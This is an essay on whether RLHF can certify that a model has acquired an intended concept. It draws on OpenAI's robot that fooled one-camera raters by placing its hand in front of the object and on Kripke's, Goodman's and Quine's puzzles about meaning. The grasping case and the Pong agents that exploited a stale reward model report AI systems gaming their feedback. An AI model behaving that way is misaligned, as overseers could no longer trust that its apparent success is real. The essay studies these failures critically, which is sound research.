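# Whether human feedback can certify that a learned model has acquired the intended concept

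## How human comparisons train a model, and what certification would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Engineers use it for behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. A rater, meaning a person whose judgements train or test the system, picks the better of two outputs. One network learns to predict these picks, and another learns to produce outputs that the first scores highly. The method took its standard form in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried it on robots and Atari games, and it later became a usual stage in training chatbots.

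OpenAI's 2017 announcement *Learning from human preferences* reports that a simulated robot leg called Hopper learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of clips. This took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but they considered the resulting backflip much less elegant.

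The other robot was being trained to grasp objects with its hand. It learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to raters to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which retells the case, points out that raters saw the scene from only one angle. OpenAI then drew thick white lines into the scene, which let raters judge depth.

The evidence here is thin. OpenAI described the grasping robot in a few sentences and an animation, without a count of comparisons or failures, and the technical paper from the same collaboration leaves it out, so we can't tell from this case how common such failures are. It is still a very good example because what went wrong is easy to see. The intended concept, which the people giving feedback wanted the robot to track, was *being grasped*. *Looking grasped from one camera* was a correlated feature,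 since an object that looks grasped often is, but not always. It was also a rival concept because it fitted every choice the fooled raters had made.

### From two clips to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the full procedure. The robot starts by moving at random. A rater sees two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell. The contractors who did most of this work took three to five seconds per pair. They were instructed to judge only what they saw happen in the clip.

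These choices train the reward model, a network that gives each moment of behaviour a number. The score of a clip, written r, is the sum of its numbers. To get from scores to choices, the researchers used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A. A lead of 2 points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course that only differences matter, so adding 10 points to every clip's score would change none of these probabilities. He also calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming that raters answer at random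 10% of the time, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring clip never exceeds 95%, however large its lead.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores clip A 1 point above clip B, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and training excludes pairs marked "can't tell".

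The robot's behaviour comes from a policy, a network that turns what the robot observes into actions. The policy learns by trial and error to collect as much predicted reward as it can. Meanwhile, the raters keep comparing clips of its latest behaviour, and the reward model keeps learning from their choices.

When a clip of a real grasp and a clip of a seeming one look the same on the screen, the rater has a 50% chance of picking either, regardless of which is real. The answer therefore carries no information about which grasp is real, and a thousand more such answers would add none. They would still affect training. Half a vote for each clip gives the lowest penalty when the scores are equal, so ties train the reward model to give the same score to a real grasp and an empty hand in front of the lens. Both clips score higher than one in which the hand is plainly off to the side. The policy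 can then earn its reward either way, and covering the object is presumably easier to discover by chance than closing the fingers around it.

Giving the reward model better data than the rater would not have helped much. In the paper's simulated-robot tasks, the reward model did have better data, since it read quantities such as positions and velocities while the rater watched a video. A network with such inputs might be able to distinguish a real grasp from a fake one, but training on the rater's labels would never reward it for doing so. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classifies this as partial observability, meaning that the rater doesn't see everything that bears on the answer. Christiano and colleagues had run into a milder version of the problem. They removed the standard simulated tasks'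 penalty for large torques because a person watching a video can't see torque.

The researchers trained several reward models side by side and preferred to ask raters about pairs on which those models disagreed. This rule would be unlikely to catch the problem, because reward models that all learned from the same fooled raters would tend to agree about the empty hand. The white lines worked because they let the rater see the difference between a real and a seeming grasp, and the rater's choices could then help the reward model distinguish the two.

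### Feedback in 2026

The same procedure has been used to train language models, with written answers in place of clips. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, fitted a reward model with the same logistic formula, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to score highly on it.

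Human choices are now one of several sources of feedback used in training. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic still pays workers for "preference selection" and aims the later stages of training at the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used in reinforcement learning. Other feedback involves no human rater. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes AI feedback, where another model makes the comparisons, from verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. Developers also use rubrics, which split the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. A judge model scores each criterion and the scores add up to one reward, so the result depends heavily on how good the judge is, as *A Cheap Verifier is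 Good Enough* (2026) warns. Many systems mix these signals because, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check, whereas reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but are opaque.

None of this solves the grasping problem. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution isn't affected by fatigue or charm, but it will pass a correct answer reached through bad reasoning. If a judge model supplies the comparisons, someone has to ask whether the judge has the concept.

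### What it is to have a concept

The claim that a network has the concept of being grasped means at least that the network correctly separates real grasps from everything else. A stored list of every clip with its right answer would also do that, so the claim must also cover cases that are new to the network, such as a new object, a different table or a second camera.

A network can succeed even on new cases without having the intended concept. Suppose it scores how high an object has risen from the table. It will be right about every object that the hand grips and lifts, including objects not in its training data, but wrong when the hand scoops up an object on the back of the hand. To have the concept, the network has to sort cases correctly *because* of the right property, which here is the grip.

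This last requirement matters because nobody tests every possible case. The reason a network answers correctly in the tested cases justifies expecting correct answers in others, and that expectation is most of what people want when they ask whether a model "really" has a concept. Perhaps nobody would care how a network reached its answers if they were right in every possible case. None of this requires the network to be conscious or able to define the word.

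Grasping is also an unusually well-defined concept. It is less clear what raters mean by "helpful" or "honest", or whether they all mean the same thing. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert points out that a single preference score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the influence of the rater's culture and the interface. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement on the remaining 27% is surely due to carelessness, and some may be due to raters judging by different concepts.

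### The reward model, the policy and the representation inside

"The model has the concept" can be a claim about the reward model, the policy, or a representation inside either network, and one of these claims can be true while another is false.

The usual test of a reward model is whether it predicts raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. This suggests that the models had learned something the raters shared, and hadn't just memorised individual quirks. But the test measures agreement with raters, so a reward model for the grasping robot could have passed it perfectly and still given full reward when the robot's hand was empty.

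Reward models can also fail when no rater has been fooled. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human raters with labels computed from the game's true score, and collected them only at the start of training. In Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain that this kind of failure happens because, once feedback stops, the reward model has to estimate the value of situations that nobody has judged, and it can overestimate them.

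The policy can fail to learn the concept even if every reward is correct. Suppose the object was always in the same spot during training. A policy that closes the hand at that spot would earn full reward, but it would miss the object if somebody moved it. Casper and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from a bad reward model, and one that cannot be fully solved within RLHF.

A representation is a pattern of activity inside a network that varies with some property of the world. The policy that faked its grasps may well have needed to track where the object was relative to the hand and the camera. If so, it could have contained a good representation of whether it was holding the object, and still earned its reward without using that representation to grip. Finding the concept inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network acts on it. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues wrote that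 they could not infer their model's beliefs, and instead measured whether its statements were true.

The distinction matters because people often test one of these through another. Casper and colleagues say the usual way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy against it and then ask people what they think of the results. This test relies on human approval, as the training did, so whatever fooled the raters in training will probably fool them again.

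### What it would take to certify

The most demanding kind of certification would require evidence that fits no concept except *being grasped*. There is a general argument that some rival concept always fits a finite record of agreement, so feedback alone may be unable to meet this standard.

A weaker form of certification is a statistical bound on how often the model departs from the intended concept. Suppose somebody checks 900 randomly drawn grasps and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 0.33%, the chance of finding none would be about 5%, so with 95% confidence the error rate is below a third of a percent. (The rule of thumb for this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases checked.) This calculation requires the checked cases to be a random sample of the cases the robot will meet later. The 900 comparisons used to train the backflip were not such a sample, because they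 came from a policy that kept changing and the method selected pairs for their uncertainty.

The bound also needs a correct answer key. If the key is the judgment of a rater looking through one camera, 900 clean cases limit only how often raters would object, and the hand could have been empty every time. Even a good bound doesn't show which concept the model has. If real and apparent grasps differ in only one case in a thousand, a policy that tracks appearances will fall well within the limit. This may be good enough for a robot that sorts parcels, but not if the rare case is the one that matters or if someone can cause it deliberately.

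The weakest standard is reasonable grounds for attributing the concept. People apply it to each other all the time. They judge what a colleague means by "grasp" from how she handles varied and awkward cases, and perhaps from how she learned the word, without ruling out every odd thing she might mean. If she does something strange, they withdraw the attribution. Calling this certification would be a stretch, since the strict sense implies a proof against all rival concepts or a bound on errors. It may still be enough to act on when a mistake would do little harm.

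The backflip robot does rather well by this weaker standard. Hopper moves in a flat plane, so a video from the side hides little except the forces in its joints, and something that looks like a backflip from there more or less is one. But this is true because of how Hopper moves and where the camera is. Raters were also satisfied with the grasping robot, and their choices could not have distinguished the two cases.

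## Why many concepts fit any finite record of agreement

A second camera would have exposed the empty hand, but no number of cameras, objects and raters would make *being grasped* the only concept that fits the feedback. Suppose raters have sorted 900 clips into grasps and failures, and ten more clips are waiting. Each of the ten could go either way, so 2^10, or 1,024, ways of sorting all 910 clips agree with the raters on the first 900. If the raters sort five more, 32 ways remain. Only one remains once they have sorted every clip, but a working robot produces new clips every minute.

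Most of those 1,024 concepts look silly because they count one clip as a grasp and a nearly identical clip as a failure for no reason anyone could give. People discard such concepts without noticing. Several twentieth-century philosophers asked what justifies discarding them, and their best-known examples use the made-up words "quus", "grue" and "gavagai".

### Quus, grue and gavagai

Saul Kripke's example comes from his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, which presents an argument he found in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine a woman who has done plenty of sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Today she has to work out 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. His suggestion is that by "plus" she has always meant some other function, which he calls quus. The Internet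 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives its definition:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

She can't use her earlier answers to refute him, because addition and quus agree on all of them. Both give 22 for 12 and 10, which she once worked out, and both give 112 even for 56 and 56. But in today's problem, 68 + 57, neither number is less than 57, so the second line of the definition applies and quus gives 5. If she has meant quus all along, her answer today is her first mistake.

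She could object that she learned addition as a general rule, not from a list of answers, and that the rule covers 68 + 57. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic replies that the rule is open to deviant interpretations too. If she says that she always counted the two heaps together, he can ask what she meant by "counted". Replacing raters' choices with written criteria runs into the same difficulty. A rubric line such as "the object must be held" will help a judge model only if the model already has the right concept of being held.

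Nelson Goodman had raised a related problem in lectures in London in 1953. In his example, an emerald is *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about the first emerald dug up after that date, which will be blue if all emeralds are grue. Everyone expects it to be green, but the past record supports both descriptions equally well.

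*Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, 1983) also gives a less exotic example. Every word Goodman's audience had heard so far came before the final sentence of his lecture, but presumably nobody expected this perfect regularity to continue through the final sentence. Past regularities support some predictions and not others, so an appeal to "what has always happened" is useless until someone specifies which regularities count.

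In an example W. V. Quine gave in 1960, a linguist visits people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions and finds that people assent when a rabbit is there and dissent when there isn't one, so she translates it as "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit, and so is a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing won't help her, because she can't point to a rabbit without also pointing to its parts and to a stage of its life.

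The linguist might touch a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is *the same* as that one. She would expect a yes if the word means "rabbit" and a no if it means "rabbit part". But to ask this, she needs the local expression for "is the same as", and the expression she has found may mean "belongs to the same animal as". If it does, she should expect a yes even if "gavagai" means "rabbit part". Quine argued that one can always make such adjustments elsewhere in the translation, so that both versions fit everything the speakers say and everything they would say.

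These examples, which philosophers often mention together, concern different questions. Goodman assumes we know what "green" and "grue" mean, and asks which prediction about emeralds is justified. The next emerald will have a definite colour, which anyone can check by looking. Quine asks which translation is correct, and looking can't settle that because the rival translations never lead to different observations. He thought ordinary evidence was enough to translate the one-word sentence "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit", but that there was no correct translation to find for the *word*, or for most sentences further from observation. Kripke's sceptic doubts whether there is any fact about what the woman meant, and he lets her cite her whole inner life as evidence, which Quine's linguist had no access to.

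### Ignorance and absence of fact

Kripke's puzzle is about whether any fact makes it true that the woman meant plus rather than quus. Miller, in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, quotes Kripke's comment that the problem "may appear to be epistemological", that is, about how anyone can know which she meant. But the sceptic grants that her memory is perfect and her arithmetic is sound, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, quotes the passage on which the puzzle rests, where Kripke observes that in the past he gave himself only finitely many examples of the function. The sceptic concludes that if someone could survey everything the woman ever did or thought and still find nothing that favours plus over quus, then there was no fact about which one she meant.

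Kripke rejected the conclusion that nobody means anything, calling it "insane and intolerable", and his own solution relied on a speaker's agreement with a community. Still, his puzzle illustrates a distinction that people easily miss when they argue about what a model "really" learned.

The problem may be *ignorance*, meaning that the model has one concept and not the other, but the evidence so far doesn't show which. More evidence, or evidence of a different kind, might show it. Or the problem may be *absence of fact*, meaning that even complete knowledge of the model and its history would fit both concepts, so further testing would be pointless.

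The raters who judged the grasping robot were ignorant of a fact, since the hand either held the object or didn't. OpenAI's white lines could help them only because there was something to know. There is also a definite answer to whether the policy would have kept putting its hand in front of the object after someone moved the camera.

A version of Quine's problem exists for the robot, but it is harmless. One could describe the intended concept as *being an object that the hand grips* or as *having an undetached part that the hand grips*. Both descriptions apply to exactly the same clips, so a person who wants parcels moved has no reason to care which one a network has learned.

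Cases with no fact of the matter are easier to find on the human side. Suppose the robot lifts a parcel by a loop of string that has caught on its finger. If the raters never thought about string, and would disagree about it now, there may be no fact about whether they wanted the robot to do this. Collecting their votes would create an answer, and it would be misleading to call that answer a discovery about the concept they had all along.

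### What the learner would do in every case

The most popular answer to Kripke appeals to what the woman *would* have said. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have answered 125, and this was true of her although nobody asked. On this view, called dispositionalism, meaning plus by "plus" consists in being disposed to give the sum, and having the concept of a cat consists in being disposed to apply the word "cat" to cats. This rules out quus as first defined. It also comes close to how an engineer might think about a model, whose concept would be whichever one matches its behaviour across all possible inputs, not just the tested ones.

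Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for such numbers, and then the woman's dispositions fit both functions equally well.

Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary objects have dispositions that go beyond anything that could happen to them. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. He suggested that the woman could likewise be disposed to add the enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian seems right that the cases differ. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his answer, the glass could break near Alpha Centauri while being just as it is now, but the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add the enormous numbers.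 With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to be world champion now.

Kripke's other objection is that a theory on which dispositions settle meaning can't account for systematic mistakes. Suppose that Smith always forgets to carry. For 19 + 19 he adds the nines to get 18, writes down the 8, drops the 1, and gets 28. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions settle what he means, then he means *adding without carrying*, and 28 is the right answer.

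Jared Warren tried to repair dispositionalism in 2020 by counting only what a person does in normal conditions, when she isn't drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. He also required the disposition to be stable, so that the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as she does more sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a quus-like function but kept mistakenly giving the sum would also meet these conditions. Excluding her would require a description of "normal" that already presupposed that she meant addition. She is a strange case, and a dispositionalist could deny that she is possible. Smith seems a more serious problem because he forgets to carry even when sober and well rested.

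A third objection underlies both. If the woman means addition, she *should* answer 125, whether or not she will. A complete list of the answers she will give does not specify which answers she should give.

These objections apply differently when the learner is a network. Anyone who has its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can compute its output for any input, which nobody can do for a person. If the network picks its answers partly at random, they can compute the probabilities. They don't have to wait for a case to arise or guess what the network would have done last year.

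Knowing the weights helps most with finitude. A network that scores a single greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256^7,056 possible inputs, a number with about 17,000 digits. We could never check them all one at a time, but there are finitely many, the network can process each one, and the weights determine every score. No image is inaccessible to the network in the way that an enormous number is inaccessible to the woman. So if two functions of the image differ anywhere, there is a fact about which of them the network computes, and we are ignorant of it only because we haven't checked the right images.

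A language model differs slightly because it can take in only a limited length of text. Kripke's revised quus could still differ from addition on pairs of numbers too long to fit, but this is of little concern because no user could enter those sums.

The weights do much less to settle what counts as a mistake. Kripke considered and rejected the suggestion that a person means addition because she works like an adding machine. Suppose, for example, that an adding machine uses a simple circuit that stores whole numbers in eight bits. It can't represent anything above 255 and starts again from zero past that limit, so it gives 44 for 200 + 100. An engineer who wanted ordinary addition will call this an overflow error, while one who wanted arithmetic that wraps around at 256 will call it correct. Both know everything about the circuit and disagree only about its intended purpose.

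The same goes for a reward model that gives a high score to an empty hand in front of the lens. The score is the same whether the model has the concept of being grasped and was misled by the picture, or has the concept of looking grasped and scored the picture correctly.

People get fooled without losing their concepts. Quine told his linguist to match words to patterns of light at the eye, not to rabbits, because a convincing fake rabbit would draw the same "yes" as a real one. We don't conclude that the speaker's word means "looks like a rabbit", partly because the speaker would presumably take the answer back after a closer look. A network could have a comparable disposition if it took in two views of the scene. If its score fell when the second view showed a gap between hand and object, that would be some reason to call the high score for the first view alone a mistake. A network with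 one fixed camera can't take a closer look, so there is much less reason to describe it as "fooled".

Certification, though, may not require deciding what the network itself means. A high score for an empty hand is an error by the standard of the people who gave the feedback, and that standard determines what the outputs should be, which no list of outputs can show. So perhaps the deepest objection to dispositionalism as a theory of meaning does little to undermine a bound on how often a model departs from what people wanted.

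Whether a departure is a slip or the correct application of a rival concept still matters. Slips caused by blur or bad lighting would be scattered among the clips, whereas a reward model that tracks appearance will overrate *every* well-placed empty hand, and a policy in training can learn to place its hand that way.

Some philosophers conclude that facts about meaning are basic and can't be explained in other terms. Kripke thought this move desperate, because it leaves the supposed state completely mysterious. Boghossian has taken it furthest, arguing in 2015 that if there are definite facts about meaning, non-semantic facts don't settle them. For networks, this would seem to allow two exact copies of a model to have different concepts. Even if they could, no test would ever show it, so the view doesn't help someone decide whether to switch the robot on.

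### Simple and natural concepts

If the weights leave too many images to check, one might still hope to rank the rival concepts and discard the bad ones. On this view, plus is a better hypothesis than quus because quus has an extra clause and an arbitrary 57.

Kripke and, later, Crispin Wright objected that this gets the woman's knowledge of her own meaning wrong. She knows what she means without reviewing her past answers and inferring that addition is the simplest function that explains them. The objection is fair when the question is how people know their own minds, but it has little force against an engineer studying a network. The engineer is an outside observer with a record of behaviour to explain, and scientists in that position routinely prefer simpler hypotheses.

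A worse difficulty is that simplicity depends on vocabulary. "Grue" seems complicated because its definition mentions a date. But suppose some people grew up with the word "grue" and its partner "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as applying to grue things examined before the date and to bleen things otherwise, so "green" would seem suspiciously complicated to them. Counting the clauses in each definition therefore can't settle which concept is simpler.

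Goodman accepted this and looked for the difference in the history of the words. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both have supporting cases, no counterexamples, and many cases still unexamined. The green hypothesis overrides the other because people have long used "green" in predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". Goodman called this entrenchment. On his account, the difference between good and bad predictions depends on how people have actually described the world.

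This may be a good account of which predictions we should accept, but it gives no reason to expect a network to make the same ones. A robot's reward model that starts from random weights has no history of using "green", "grasped" or any other word. A language model trained on human writing, however, may well have learned our habits along with our words, since "green" appears in that writing vastly more often than "grue". But a model can use a word as people do while its scores depend on something else.

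In David Lewis's 1983 version, naturalness doesn't depend on human habits. He held that some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that share them really are alike, whether or not anyone ever speaks of them. Instances of adding resemble each other in a way that instances of quadding don't. In Lewis's phrase, "quadding is worse by a disjunction". On his view, the right meaning is the most natural of those that fit what a speaker does and would do. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties, such as charge, and mathematical functions, such as addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people are usually authoritative about what they mean, and it is hard to see why they would be if the structure of the universe determined what they meant.

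Lewis's theory has a more basic limitation when applied to a network, because it ranks interpretations of a learner whose behaviour is already settled and doesn't determine that behaviour. A programmer could write quus in two lines of code, and the program would output 5 for 68 + 57 however unnatural quus is. Even if being grasped is a natural property, we can conclude that the network will probably track it only if we also assume that training tends to produce networks that follow natural properties. That assumption may be true, perhaps only for some architectures, but it is an empirical claim about training that Lewis's argument doesn't support.

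Quine noticed that his linguist relied on a similar premise. When she writes down "rabbit", she assumes that the speakers are enough like her to have a short word for rabbits and no short word for rabbit parts. He didn't object to this as a working policy, as long as she didn't mistake it for a law about how people speak.

He also described a way to check such an assumption. A child who learns "red" from examples must already find some things more alike than others. Otherwise, a dozen lessons with red objects would prepare the child no better for a thirteenth red object than for a blue one. To find out what the child finds alike, we can reward the child for calling crimson "red", discourage the word for yellow, and see whether the child extends it to pink or to orange. If the child extends it to pink but not orange, then for this child pink is closer to crimson than orange is. Every learner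 that goes beyond its examples ranks the possibilities somehow. Shared biology gives us some reason to expect other people's rankings to resemble ours before we test them, but with a network we mostly have to test. In 2026, Barman and colleagues used quus to design tests.

Even a learner that ranked concepts exactly as we do could end up with the wrong one. Unlike grue, *looking grasped* needs no dates or odd exceptions, and people use the concept every day. For a network with a single camera, it may well be simpler than *being grasped*, because the pixels are enough to settle whether something looks grasped, while a grip depends on contact and force, which the image may not show. A preference for simple concepts would then favour *looking grasped*. The order might be reversed for a network that read pressure sensors in the fingertips, since firm pressure from both sides is a short description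 of a grip.

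## Whether shared practice or training history fixes the concept

In his own solution to the puzzle, Kripke accepted the sceptic's claim that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus and not quus, but he questioned why anybody needed such a fact. People say "she means addition by 'plus'" all the time, with good reasons, and find it useful to say so. This solution doesn't depend on how simple or natural addition is. Kripke called it a *sceptical* solution, as opposed to a *straight* solution, which would have found the missing fact.

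### What agreement licenses

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke asked when people may properly say "she means addition" and what use saying it is to them, rather than what would make the sentence true. They may say it when her answers agree with theirs "in enough cases, especially the simple ones", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, and when her wrong answers are not often bizarre.

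Kripke illustrated why people talk about what someone means by a word with a customer who hands a grocer a slip reading "five red apples". The grocer counts aloud to five and hands over an apple at each number. Customers need to know which grocers count as they do, and "he means five by 'five'" is a short way to tell them.

Kripke's condition gives a plausible result for Smith, who always forgets to carry and so gets 28 for 19 + 19. His neighbours can say that he means addition but makes mistakes, because he sets out the sum as they do, gets 12 + 10 right, and goes wrong at a step they can point to. Presumably he will also cross out the 28 when somebody shows him the missing 1. If he kept defending it, they would have less and less reason to say that he meant addition. If someone answered 5 to 68 + 57, with no working that anybody recognised, they would stop saying that he meant addition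 much sooner.

People can always withdraw an attribution of this kind. On the sceptical solution, the only connection between the woman's meaning addition and her answering 125 is that if she stops giving answers like 125, other people will stop saying that she means addition. Kripke thought that we tend to read this connection backwards and suppose that she will answer 125 *because* she means addition, as if the meaning were a mechanism inside her that produced her answers. Other people may be entirely justified in saying that she means addition, but this doesn't guarantee what she will answer next.

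The best case for relying on raters' agreement starts from the evidence we accept about people. An employer who hires an accountant has seen some certificates and perhaps some past work, and this finite record fits quus as well as plus. If such a record is enough for an accountant, it looks like a double standard to demand more of a network that has agreed with its raters on thousands of varied cases.

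But the employer also relies on the fact that people who agree about small sums nearly always go on to agree about large ones. Kripke treated this as a brute fact, but it is a fact about people, and centuries of bookkeeping support it. An engineer who infers from 900 agreed clips that a network will agree about the next 900 needs a comparable track record for networks trained in the same way, and the grasping robot would count as a failure in that record.

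### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Kripke brought in the community because he thought a person considered alone couldn't make a mistake. A Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone on an island since birth might call certain things "green", then one day confidently call a blue thing green. He could check this only against his own confidence, and he is confident. Whatever seems right to him is right, so it is pointless to talk about "right" at all. A second person on the island could disagree with him.

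Simon Blackburn objected that a whole community is in the same position as Crusoe. If everybody on the island confidently calls the blue thing green, nobody disagrees, and whatever seems right to them is right. He also applied the argument from finitude to the community, since everyone's combined dispositions are still finite and can't rule out Kripke's revised quus any more than one person's can.

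The finitude objection doesn't damage Kripke's position much, since he never claimed that the community's agreement made the woman mean plus. It is a problem for Paul Horwich, who holds that people mean by a word whatever their community means by it, and that the community's dispositions settle what that is. It is also a problem for anyone who hopes to certify a model by agreement alone, however many raters agree.

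Blackburn's other objection matters more for human feedback, because the grasping robot was a small example of it. Every rater who looked through the one camera could agree that an empty hand held the object. If their agreement settled what counts as a grasp, the robot would have grasped the object, which is plainly false. The obvious explanation is that the raters belong to a larger community with other ways to check. People can walk round the table, tug at the object, or lift the hand and see whether the object comes with it. By those standards the raters were wrong, as they would surely admit.

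The larger community can be wrong too. Suppose every jeweller in a country accepts an alloy as gold because it passes all their tests. If somebody then invents a test that the alloy fails, people will say that it never was gold, not that it stopped being gold. A defender of Kripke can accept this, because giving up old verdicts when better evidence arrives is part of how people use the word "gold". But then the agreement that matters has to include how people would respond to evidence they don't yet have, not just the verdicts they give at a single moment.

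Some critics doubt that rule-following needs a community. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued that a practice requires only that someone repeat an action regularly, which Crusoe could do alone. Blackburn suggested that Crusoe could compare his use of a sign today with the marks he made in the past. John McDowell agreed that a community is needed but rejected the scepticism. He thought the paradox arises only if we assume that understanding a rule means interpreting it. People who grew up with signposts go where they point without interpreting them, because that is the custom they learned, and McDowell saw nothing wrong with calling it a fact that this is what signposts mean.

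The sceptical solution may also be incoherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it relies on a rule of its own, roughly "say that she means addition only if her answers agree with ours". If there are no facts about which rules people follow, there is no fact about whether anybody follows this one. George Wilson responds that Kripke's sceptic refutes only one picture of meaning, in which a speaker fixes a standard in advance for every possible case. On Wilson's alternative, what people mean by a word gets settled over time.

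Whichever side of this dispute is right, a feedback verdict has to be checked against something besides the impression of the moment, whether that is the judgment of neighbours, a custom or Crusoe's old marks.

### Whether raters form a community

A panel of raters may do very little of this kind of checking. Suppose a rater watches the robot from the side one afternoon and realises that the hand she approved that morning was empty. In conversation she would take back her verdict, and her colleagues would start to question theirs. But the dataset still contains her choice from the morning, and the reward model will keep learning from it unless somebody removes it.

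Collecting new comparisons throughout training brings the arrangement closer to a practice. It can prevent failures like the endless rallies in Pong, where feedback had stopped early. But new comparisons made through the same camera would repeat the old mistake. With the grasping robot, OpenAI's researchers did what a community does when its members are wrong. They noticed the mistake and changed the scene so that raters could see the difference. So whether a model's raters form a community in the required sense also depends on whether somebody can discover that they are wrong, correct or outweigh the old labels, and retrain the model.

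Guardo (2025), in *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism*, accepts that no criteria determine the correct use of a word, but denies that this makes communication impossible. He proposes to understand meaning instead as agreement in dispositions or, for an isolated speaker, as stability of dispositions. This account seems a promising fit for networks, because anybody with the weights can compute their dispositions.

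Whether the reward model agrees with the rater depends on which dispositions have to match. The rater at the screen and the reward model are both disposed to approve the empty hand, but only the rater is disposed to withdraw that approval after seeing the hand from the side. If agreement has to include such corrections, the reward model fails to agree with the rater, which seems the right result. If only first verdicts count, the two agree, and without correctness criteria it is hard to see how Guardo could say that both are wrong.

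*Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (2025) raises a more general doubt, aimed mainly at Warren. It argues that meaning and dispositions can diverge even under the conditions he imposed. It concludes that standard dispositionalist accounts presuppose norms independent of anyone's dispositions, and so don't explain meaning. Guardo could perhaps reply that he never meant to recover the norms.

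Tinto (2026), in *Beyond Observable Performance*, also starts from Kripke but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that meeting external criteria isn't enough for competence with language. A competent speaker also takes part in a community's normative practices, which requires what she calls sanctionability. For example, when Smith writes 28 where his neighbours write 38, they notice the difference, but they also hold that he *should* have written 38 and expect him to correct or defend his answer.

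Training penalises a wrong score and adjusts the weights, which might look like a sanction. But the adjustment doesn't by itself show that the model has acknowledged a mistake, any more than recalibrating a thermostat does. A chatbot is a harder case because it can defend or withdraw an answer when a user objects, although it may also withdraw a correct answer under pressure.

If Tinto is right, a network could sort every grasp correctly forever and still lack competence, because nobody could hold it to account. That might not matter to the owner of a parcel warehouse, so Tinto's condition is too demanding if all we want is a bound on errors. But it does address what happens after the network makes a mistake and somebody points it out, which a good record doesn't show.

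### Kinds of events that raters have not met

Even a healthy practice doesn't settle every case. Wittgenstein wrote in *On Certainty* that "our rules leave loopholes open, and the practice has to speak for itself", but for an entirely new kind of case, there may not be any practice yet.

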